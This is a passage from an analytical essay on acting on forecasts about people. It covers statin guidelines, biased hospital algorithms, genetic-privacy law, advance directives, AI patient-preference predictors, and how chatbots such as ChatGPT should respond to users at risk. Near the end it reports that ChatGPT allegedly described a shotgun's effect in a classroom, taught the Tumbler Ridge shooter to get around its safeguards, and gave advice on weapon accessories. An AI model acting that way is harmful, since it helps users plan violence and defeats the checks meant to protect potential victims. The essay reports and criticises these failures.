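In March 2026, American heart organisations published a new guideline on who should get such drugs. It uses the PREVENT equations, which estimate risk from facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) says doctors should begin to consider treatment when someone's ten-year risk reaches 3%. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) attributes this threshold to trials in which statins did more good than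 harm at that level of risk and above. PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower than those of the older equations, so a patient's estimated risk may have nearly halved with no change in her health.

If 1,000 people each have a 3% risk and nobody treats them, about 30 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If statins prevent a quarter of these, seven or eight people benefit, and more than 990 take a pill every day for a decade and gain nothing. The employer's violence software was right about 1.8% of the people it flagged, which isn't much worse than 3%. Yet hardly anyone is outraged when a doctor offers a statin at a 3% risk. The patient can refuse it, trials show that it works, and the doctor is using the forecast to help the patient.

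### When one of these conditions is missing

Suppose a health service made statins compulsory at a 3% risk. One patient watched her mother live with the effects of a stroke and would take a statin at a 1% risk. Another gets muscle pain from statins and wouldn't take one even at 10%. The two patients have different values of B and C in the threshold formula. Guideline writers have to assume typical values, but consent lets each patient apply her own. A compulsory programme would override the second patient's choice to prevent an illness that would harm mainly her.

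The evidence gets weaker as forecasts get longer. The 2026 guideline also considers a person's risk over 30 years. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more American adults now qualify for a statin, with the largest increase among middle-aged people whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is raised. Patient Care Online (2026) describes a second study that puts the increase at 21 million adults, most of them with a ten-year risk below the 3% threshold. That study didn't estimate how many heart attacks the extra prescriptions would prevent or how many side effects they would cause.

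The reason for the 3% threshold doesn't directly apply to these people. Supporters can argue that cholesterol damages arteries over decades, so waiting for the ten-year risk to rise means treating people late. That is plausible, but no trial has kept people on a statin for 30 years, and a doctor who offers a statin on this basis should tell the patient that. EBSCO's summary of the guideline suggests a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries when the ten-year risk is borderline or intermediate and the decision is uncertain. The scan shows existing damage, so it replaces part of the forecast with an observed fact.

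The third condition fails when someone else gets the forecast. A life insurer that learned of a woman's 30-year risk could charge her more. Better evidence that statins work wouldn't help her much, because the insurer isn't offering to treat her. If she expects a higher premium, she may avoid the test that would have led her to start treatment.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

A forecast meant to help patients can also fail some of them by predicting the wrong thing. The best-known case is the health-care model described at the start, which predicted costs as a stand-in for need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied it at a large American hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care, and automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%.

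Among patients at that cut-off, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The model predicted costs fairly accurately for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that eliminating the gap in illness would have raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

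In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health organisations that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination caused by such tools. Doctors have also removed race from several medical formulas. PREVENT leaves it out, whereas the equations it replaced calculated risk separately for Black and white patients. Removing race wouldn't have fixed the cost model, which never used it. A hospital has to check what its model predicts as well as its inputs. It is unclear how many hospitals still rank patients by cost.

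### What insurers and employers may use

The main American law on health forecasts, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces the employment rules. Its *Genetic Information Discrimination* explains that genetic information includes family medical history because people often use it to predict someone's future risk. The agency says employers may never base decisions on such information because it "is not relevant to an individual's current ability to work". This is close to the strict view that institutions should judge people only on observed facts.

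GINA restricts forecasts according to what they are based on, which produces some odd results. The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* notes that under the employment regulations a cholesterol test isn't a genetic test.

| What an employer learns about a worker | Does GINA cover it? |
|---|---|
| A genetic test shows a raised risk of heart disease | Yes |
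| Her father had a heart attack at 45 | Yes |
| Her cholesterol is high | No |
| She already has heart disease | No |
| Software infers a risk of heart disease from her shopping | Apparently not |

Other laws fill some of these gaps, including the Americans with Disabilities Act, which limits how employers get and use medical information. But GINA doesn't apply to employers with fewer than 15 staff. According to the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, it also doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurers.

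The agency's reason for restricting employers wouldn't apply to a life insurer, whose business is to predict when people will die. Insurers also worry that someone who learns she has a fatal genetic disease will buy a very large policy. In comments to state legislators, the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG 2026) replies that most people buy life insurance to protect their families. It suggests a compromise that Britain and Australia have tried, in which insurers ignore genetic test results for policies below a certain size, such as $500,000. Ordinary customers then have little to fear from a test, and nobody can use a secret result to buy a very large policy.

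American states can go further than GINA. Florida stops life and long-term care insurers from using genetic information, according to the Florida Institute for Pediatric Rare Diseases' *PROTECTING GENETIC INFORMATION IN INSURANCE* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to extend GINA to other biological data, such as proteins and gut bacteria. Even that extension wouldn't clearly cover a health risk inferred from someone's shopping, which raises the problem of predictive privacy.

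European law covers more of these inferences. Recital 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose British wording appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35 UK GDPR*, counts information about a person's "past, current or future" health as health data and lists "disease risk" as an example. A company that infers a customer's heart risk from her shopping therefore probably holds health data about her. Article 9 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), like the EU original, prohibits organisations from processing health or genetic data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

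The EU AI Act also classes AI systems that price life and health insurance as high-risk. The Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, tells its members that the 2026 postponement therefore applies to insurers too.

### The right not to know

The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, prohibits discrimination on grounds of genetic heritage. It also gives people a right to any information collected about their health, but "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed" (text in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1997). It binds only the countries that have ratified it, which don't include Britain or Germany.

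People most often want the right not to know a prediction about their health when they can do little about it. A child of someone with Huntington's disease, which destroys nerve cells and has no cure, has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can detect the mutation decades before symptoms appear, but most people at risk choose not to take it.

In *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001), John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue that ignorance can't be part of autonomy, because people need facts to run their own lives. A man who doesn't know he will fall ill at 45 may make plans he would otherwise have changed. Roberto Andorno replies in *The Right Not to Know* (2004) that deciding what to know is itself a way of running your life, although people have to make that choice explicitly. Andorno's argument is stronger when the information concerns only the person who refuses it. A man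 who knows he is at risk of Huntington's can plan for both possibilities without learning whether he will develop it.

The right not to know is harder to respect when a relative takes the test. If the test shows that the man's adult daughter inherited the disease through him, he must carry it too. Her claim to know is as strong as his claim not to know, so a clinic can only help her decide whether and how to tell him.

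A patient can decline a blood test, but a model such as Delphi-2M can estimate her risk of a thousand diseases from existing records without one. Offering her a particular result afterwards can hint that it is bad, so before running the model, a clinic could ask every patient which kinds of forecast they want to receive.

### A forecast of dementia takes away no rights

Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that a woman with early dementia will be unable to manage her money in two years. In England and Wales, she still controls it today. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if "at the material time" she can't make a decision for herself because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Her age or appearance alone can't establish that she lacks capacity. The Act's principles, which Legal Action Group quotes, require others to assume that she has capacity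 until someone establishes that she doesn't.

Capacity also depends on the decision. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that capacity is never assessed as a person's "theoretical ability to make decisions generally". The woman may be unable to understand the sale of her house but able to decide who visits her there.

A court decides under the Act on the balance of probabilities, so a 60% likelihood that she can't understand the sale today is enough to find that she lacks capacity, but a 99% likelihood that she won't understand it next year is not. There are good reasons for this difference. Her inability today is also an inference, but an assessor can check it by explaining the sale to her and asking what she makes of it. If she doesn't understand, she loses a decision she couldn't have made anyway. Acting on the forecast would take away a year of decisions that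 she could still make.

Waiting is risky because she may sign something ruinous before anyone notices that she has lost capacity. The Act partly addresses this by letting her make a lasting power of attorney, which names someone to manage her money or make decisions about her care. An attorney for health decisions can act only when she can't decide for herself. She has to make the document while she still has capacity, so an early forecast is useful to her even though officials may not act on it.

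She can also make an advance decision, the English form of an advance directive, to refuse particular treatments in particular circumstances. To refuse treatment that would keep her alive, she must put the decision in writing, sign it in front of a witness and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She can't use an advance decision to demand a treatment.

### Asking to be overruled

Some psychiatric patients want to arrange in advance for treatment they expect to refuse. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that her manic episodes begin with three sleepless nights and a spending spree, and that by then she refuses help. While she is well, she can write a self-binding directive asking doctors to treat her or admit her to hospital when those signs appear, even if she objects. Dutch law recognises such directives, but in England one wouldn't by itself allow a hospital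 to detain her.

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed 565 British people with the condition, and 82% endorsed such directives. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The directive rests on a forecast, but the patient makes the forecast from her own past episodes and decides what should follow from it. This avoids most objections to judging her by other people's records.

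Timing is difficult because a directive is most useful if doctors act on the early signs, when the patient who wrote it may still have the capacity to refuse. She may also have a good reason for a sign such as three sleepless nights, like a new baby. Before overruling her, doctors should at least check that the signs are the ones she described and listen to her explanation.

### Whether earlier wishes bind a changed person

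The woman with bipolar disorder will probably recover and can then say whether she is glad that her doctors followed the directive, but someone with advanced dementia won't recover. Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Margo painted the same picture every day, read a novel by opening it at random and loved peanut butter sandwiches. A medical student who described her case thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

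Dworkin imagines that Margo had signed a document years earlier, refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. He argues that doctors should respect the document, in three steps:

1. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, and critical interests, which concern what makes their life as a whole a good one.
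2. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their critical interests. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes don't override the choice she made when she could.
3. Her life is still the same life, and keeping her alive makes it worse by the standards she set for it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people have such a clear idea of how their life should go, and points out that they sign these documents knowing little about what dementia will be like for them. Margo can't revise hers after experiencing dementia, as a competent patient could revise theirs after experiencing an illness. Dresser also questions whether the woman who signed the document and the woman eating the sandwich are the same person in the sense that matters. If they aren't, the first is deciding that the second should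 die. Even if they are, Dresser thinks Margo's enjoyment of her present life should count for more than values she no longer remembers.

Part of this disagreement depends on why Margo signed her advance directive. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, her forecast was wrong, and Dresser's case for treating her is strong. If she expected to be content and still didn't want to live that way, her happiness doesn't contradict anything she believed. People who write advance directives could therefore help their doctors by giving their reasons, though this wouldn't settle the deeper dispute about whose interests count.

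In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's who had earlier requested euthanasia in writing. The doctor first put a sedative in her coffee, and her family held her when she moved during the injection. Because the woman had said several times that she didn't want to die yet, prosecutors charged the doctor with murder. The court acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may follow such a written request. English law doesn't allow euthanasia, but it does let people refuse treatment in advance. That decision is no longer valid if the person has done something clearly inconsistent with it. It is uncertain whether enjoying life as Margo did would count as inconsistent.

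### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Most people never write an advance directive, so doctors usually ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, cite a review in which relatives mispredicted patients' wishes about 32% of the time. In their own study of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over, 27.3% gave the wrong answer when asked whether their partner would want resuscitation, and others did not know. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes on medical treatment rather well or very well.

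Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts about them such as age, education and religion. When a patient couldn't make their own decision, a statistical model would estimate what someone with the same characteristics would most likely want.

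In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first version that uses machine learning, with data on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on the kind of data hospitals hold, and one that also used people's attitudes. All three predicted wishes about resuscitation better than partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

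Answering "yes" for everybody would have been right nearly as often if the proportion who wanted resuscitation among the 1,811 was similar to the 63.3% in Meier and colleagues' sample. The comparison is therefore better evidence that partners know little about each other's wishes than that the model can predict an individual's wishes well. It also covers only one question, which people answered while they were well enough to complete a survey.

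Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal object that it would decide a patient's treatment from other people's preferences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalized version, which they call the P4. Developers would take a large language model and train it further on the patient's own emails, medical records or interviews, so that it imitated her answers. They haven't yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype, but researchers have tested related systems:

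- **Kidney allocation:** In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small conventional model trained on the same 20 examples was right up to 82% of the time.
- **Planning ahead:** NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and the people using it. They may have agreed partly because the system had made a suggestion, so this figure isn't comparable with the kidney result.

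The kidney result suggests that a person's past choices contain useful information, but that a general-purpose chatbot may not extract it from a few examples. Newer models may do better, and training a model on someone's data may work better than putting examples in a prompt.

### Objections to a digital stand-in

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against using the personalized predictor, whether or not the patient left relevant statements. If she once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator, the family should read that message, with its date and context, to judge whether she meant it. Training a model on it would remove those details. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will rely on patterns among other people, such as a supposed link between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support.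 The family may not realise this, because the model's answer will sound like her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements for and against a treatment and shows them word for word.

Earp and colleagues suggest that the predictor could cite evidence for its answers, such as an old email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. But a search tool would find the same email. The case for a personalized predictor is stronger when the evidence is scattered, for example when hundreds of remarks about independence, pain and religion each prove little but together suggest the same preference. Researchers could test whether a model can combine such remarks better than a daughter reading them.

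Predictors of patients' preferences are harder to test on the patients who need them. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, where the researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to confirm it. Those patients may differ from the ones who die. Preferences also change. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their minds about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could predict.

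Earp and colleagues want to predict what the patient would have chosen when she was last able to decide. That is a reasonable aim for someone who has been unconscious since an accident. But applying it to Margo assumes that Dworkin is right, since a model trained on what she wrote before her illness would have no data on how happy she became.

Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* also warns that families and doctors could feel obliged to obey a very accurate predictor. Earp and colleagues want relatives and clinicians to use such a predictor but still make the decision themselves. This fits the Mental Capacity Act, under which whoever decides for a patient must consider her past and present wishes but act in her best interests. A prediction would be one piece of evidence about those wishes.

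Some respondents to the original proposal suggested using the predictor sooner. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style would have it draft an advance directive while the patient can still read it. If she read in the draft that she would refuse a feeding tube, she could cross that out or, if she had never thought about it, ask her doctor what living with one is like.

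## When a chatbot expects a user to come to harm or cause it

A chatbot usually has only what someone has typed and has to reply within seconds, whereas a doctor worried about a patient's future can examine her and see her again next week. On most subjects, the chatbot can say what it expects and leave the decision to the user. That approach is harder to defend when the user may be about to kill herself, or when the person in danger is someone else, who isn't in the conversation and can't object.

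### Matching the response to the evidence

Suppose a user writes that he has bought a knife and is going to stab his flatmate on Friday. The chatbot has observed a stated plan, though he may be joking or drafting a story. Another user writes that his classmates deserve to suffer, and a week later asks what time his school locks its doors. He hasn't mentioned an attack, so a chatbot that connects the two messages is inferring what he already intends. A third user has written nothing about violence, but his age, his vocabulary and the hours he keeps resemble those of earlier users who went on to hurt people. A chatbot that treated him as dangerous would be forecasting his behaviour from other people's records.

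The possible responses range from a gentler tone to a call to the police.

| Response | What a mistake costs the user | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful tone | A slightly awkward reply | A resemblance to past cases |
| Showing a crisis line | Some irritation, or a feeling of being brushed off | One worrying remark |
| Refusing information | An unfinished piece of legitimate work | A pattern across conversations, or the danger of the information itself |
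| Alerting a contact the user chose | Embarrassment and some loss of privacy | Serious signs of self-harm, after a person has read the conversation |
| Telling the police | A frightening visit, a lasting record, possibly injury or death | A credible plan to hurt someone, after a person has read the conversation |

These pairings mostly follow from the threshold formula. A user's resemblance to past cases shouldn't be enough to justify contacting the police, because planned attacks are so rare that the resemblance would nearly always be misleading. The user would also have no message to explain or take back.

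### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their chatbots

Both companies want a chatbot to keep talking to a suicidal user and direct them to help. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says he has let everyone down and might kill himself. The recommended reply acknowledges how he feels, suggests contacting someone he trusts and gives crisis numbers. OpenAI considers it a violation to change the subject, or to give only a hotline number and a remark that the chatbot isn't a therapist.

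In another example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The recommended reply suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one, but it doesn't list any flights or mention that it has left them out. This fits poorly with OpenAI's newer rule that a model shouldn't treat its forecast of a person's decision as the decision itself. The chatbot could instead say that it would rather not search for flights tonight, and explain why. These examples come from the version that OpenAI has since replaced, though Mowshowitz finds the new one similar in philosophy and practice.

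In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude always to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business using Claude has limited it to other subjects. When a request could be suspicious, they ask Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are curious or want to avoid an accident, so Claude should answer. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million means harm. But a user who asks how to get into his grandmother's bank account so that he can steal her money has given direct evidence of his intent, and Claude may stay wary of him even if he then says he was joking.

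The 1,000-person exercise uses statistics about who sends a message, but it treats all the senders alike. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in a post on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians will sometimes get a worse answer, but ChatGPT doesn't have to judge whether a particular user is dangerous.

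Other new limits do depend on the user. After warning signs in recent chats, ChatGPT will share less information that could help someone commit violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Yet the 2025 Spec prohibited the model from quitting a conversation about mental health. Ending the chat makes sense if continuing would feed the fixation, but some people who fixate on violence are also suicidal and may need to keep talking.

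### Connecting one conversation to another

In May 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to recognise cases like the question about the school's doors. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model to reread a request in light of what the user wrote earlier. Another model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, to address risks that emerge across separate conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

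OpenAI then measured how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations:

| Internal test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% better | 16% better |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% better | 52% better |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so "50% better" could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also measure how often the model responds well to danger, not how often it treats a harmless user, such as a novelist, as a risk. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, but few of those chats are ambiguous.

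Independent tests suggest that ambiguous cases are still difficult. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to a user over something he never wrote. OpenAI mentions no way for users to read or correct the notes in its announcement, whereas an employee whose colleague reports a threat can say that she misheard him.

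### Guessing who is under 18

A chatbot's estimate of a user's age is an inference about the present, and a passport can confirm or correct it. OpenAI began predicting ages in early 2026 from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. If the company is unsure, it applies its under-18 safeguards, which adults can remove by verifying their age. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists the subjects on which the model takes extra care with teenagers, including self-harm, sexualised roleplay, dangerous activities and disordered eating.

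When an institution has to guess, it is sensible to choose the error that the affected people will want to correct. Suppose OpenAI can't tell the ages of 1,000 users, of whom 300 are children. If it treats them all as adults, 300 children go without protection, and hardly any of them will complain. If it treats them all as children, 700 adults get a restricted service, but each of them has a reason to correct the mistake and a quick way to do it. If 600 do, only 100 adults are left without access to some content.

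Verification also has drawbacks. Some adults have no suitable documents, and others don't want to give a photo of their face to a company that also holds their most private conversations. The safeguards must also work. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively, called it an unacceptable risk and said it failed in five key areas.

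OpenAI is now working to apply the stricter limits on violence to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. Much like a minimum driving age, this policy isn't a judgment about whether a particular teenager is dangerous. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, she can prove her age right away, but a user it wrongly predicts will kill someone has no comparable proof to offer.

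### Ten million false alarms a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the proportion hasn't changed, about 1.5 million people a week show such signs.

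Suppose a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | People per week |
|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000,000 |
| Users with explicit signs | 1,500,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985,000 |
| All flagged | 11,335,000 |

About 12% of flags would be correct (the positive predictive value), which is high enough to justify showing a helpline number. If showing the number to someone who needs it does 1,000 times as much good as showing it unnecessarily does harm, it is worth showing whenever the chance that the user needs it is above about 0.1%. Nearly ten million people would see a phone number they didn't need, and most would ignore it.

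If OpenAI called the police about every flag instead, officers would make about 59,000 needless visits an hour. With a much better detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users, more than half of the flags would be correct, but police would still visit almost a million people a week by mistake. Even a correct flag means only that the person wrote something suggesting a plan. In a 2023 US government survey, about 3.7 million adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, and about 1.5 million said they had attempted suicide.

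Lawmakers have mostly chosen a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. New York has a similar law, and neither state's law requires operators to call the police.

OpenAI can't have people read every conversation that a detector like this would flag. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 24,000 full-time staff. A system that requires human review before any serious response must therefore flag far fewer conversations, and as a result it will miss some people in danger.

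### A contact the user chose

OpenAI also offers something between a helpline and the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can name another adult, who must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring then picks up a serious concern about self-harm, three things happen in order:

1. ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may alert the contact, and suggests ways for her to start that conversation herself.
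2. Trained staff review the situation, and aim to do so within an hour.
3. If they think the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in. It includes no details or transcript of the chat.

A user who names a trusted contact agrees to the alerts while she is well, as psychiatric patients do when they write self-binding directives. Her consent justifies alerting that contact on weaker evidence than a call to a stranger would need. But she can remove the contact at any time, perhaps when she most needs one, and the loneliest users may have nobody to name. Parents can get alerts about a linked teenager's account, but a frightened teenager may not trust a parent.

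In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect people's privacy. It did refer some threats against others. In those cases, alerting a trusted contact can't replace alerting the police, because the user usually wouldn't choose the person at risk as the contact.

### What OpenAI had seen before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Most of the victims were at the local secondary school.

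OpenAI had known about the shooter's account for eight months before the attack. It later said that its systems had detected violent content there in June 2025 and that staff had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The company banned the account instead. At the time, it contacted the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and its reviewers hadn't found credible or imminent planning.

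Requiring that harm be imminent reduces false alarms, but it excludes anyone who is still months from acting, however serious their intent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules may lose access. A ban can stop the company from helping with an attack, but it doesn't make the person less dangerous, and they can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

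Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police and no longer required a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company failed to warn the police and never delivered promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

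That week, a journalist published some of the shooter's alleged conversations with ChatGPT. In one, the chatbot vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). ChatGPT had also taught the shooter to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). The province's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had given advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*,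 2026).

If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT should have refused to describe a shooting in a classroom, and the debate about when to call the police has distracted people from this simpler failure. ChatGPT could have refused without predicting what this user would do. Refusing might not have prevented the attack, but it required much weaker evidence than a police report and would barely have inconvenienced an innocent user.

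### The duty of therapists

American therapists have faced a similar problem for decades. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist he was going to kill a young woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, decided he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

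In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. They might warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. Psychiatrists had objected that nobody in their profession could reliably predict violence. The court answered that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that the therapists here had predicted correctly.

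California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Therapists had been required to make a good forecast of whether a patient would become violent. They are now liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

This rule doesn't require the danger to be imminent. It covers a patient who says he will kill his brother next spring, while OpenAI's old policy might have excluded a user who wrote the same thing. However, a therapist has met the patient and can ask what he meant, whereas an OpenAI reviewer reads the words of a stranger who may be writing fiction.

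### Whether companies should call the police more often

One argument for wider reporting is that the victims never agreed to bear a risk so that somebody else's chats could stay private. Another is that police may have information that a company lacks. Canadian police said after the attack that officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. If OpenAI had reported the chats in June 2025, police might have seen more danger in them than the company's reviewers did. But the police already knew enough to be worried, so it is far from certain that one more report would have prevented the shooting.

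Wider reporting could also make people hide what they are thinking. A man who believes a chatbot may send officers to his door has a reason not to mention his violent thoughts, and then nobody can talk him out of them. Therapy provides some evidence of this. Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided treating such patients. This is a single study of differences between states, and people may talk to software differently than to therapists. OpenAI could check whether users disclose less after it announces a stricter policy, but its data would not include users who had left for an unmonitored chatbot.

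Police visits can also be dangerous. By the *Washington Post*'s count, about a fifth of the people American police have shot dead in recent years had signs of mental illness. A user in distress may well be armed, and an officer who arrives expecting a killer may misread what they see.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, about 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the looser criteria have increased reporting, or how often the police found a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The report would be most useful if it gave the number of accounts staff reviewed, the number they referred and what the police found.

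A credible threat with no date probably justifies a referral, but not sending armed officers that evening. Some schools and police forces have threat-assessment teams, where officers and mental health professionals assess whether someone is preparing an attack. Such a team could speak to the user's family or school first, much as REACH VET has clinicians contact patients at high risk of suicide. The team would need to read the relevant messages, because with only a warning that the user may be violent, it would know less than the reviewer did. OpenAI would then have to hand over a private conversation on suspicion, so the user should at least get a chance to explain it before anyone restricts what he can do.
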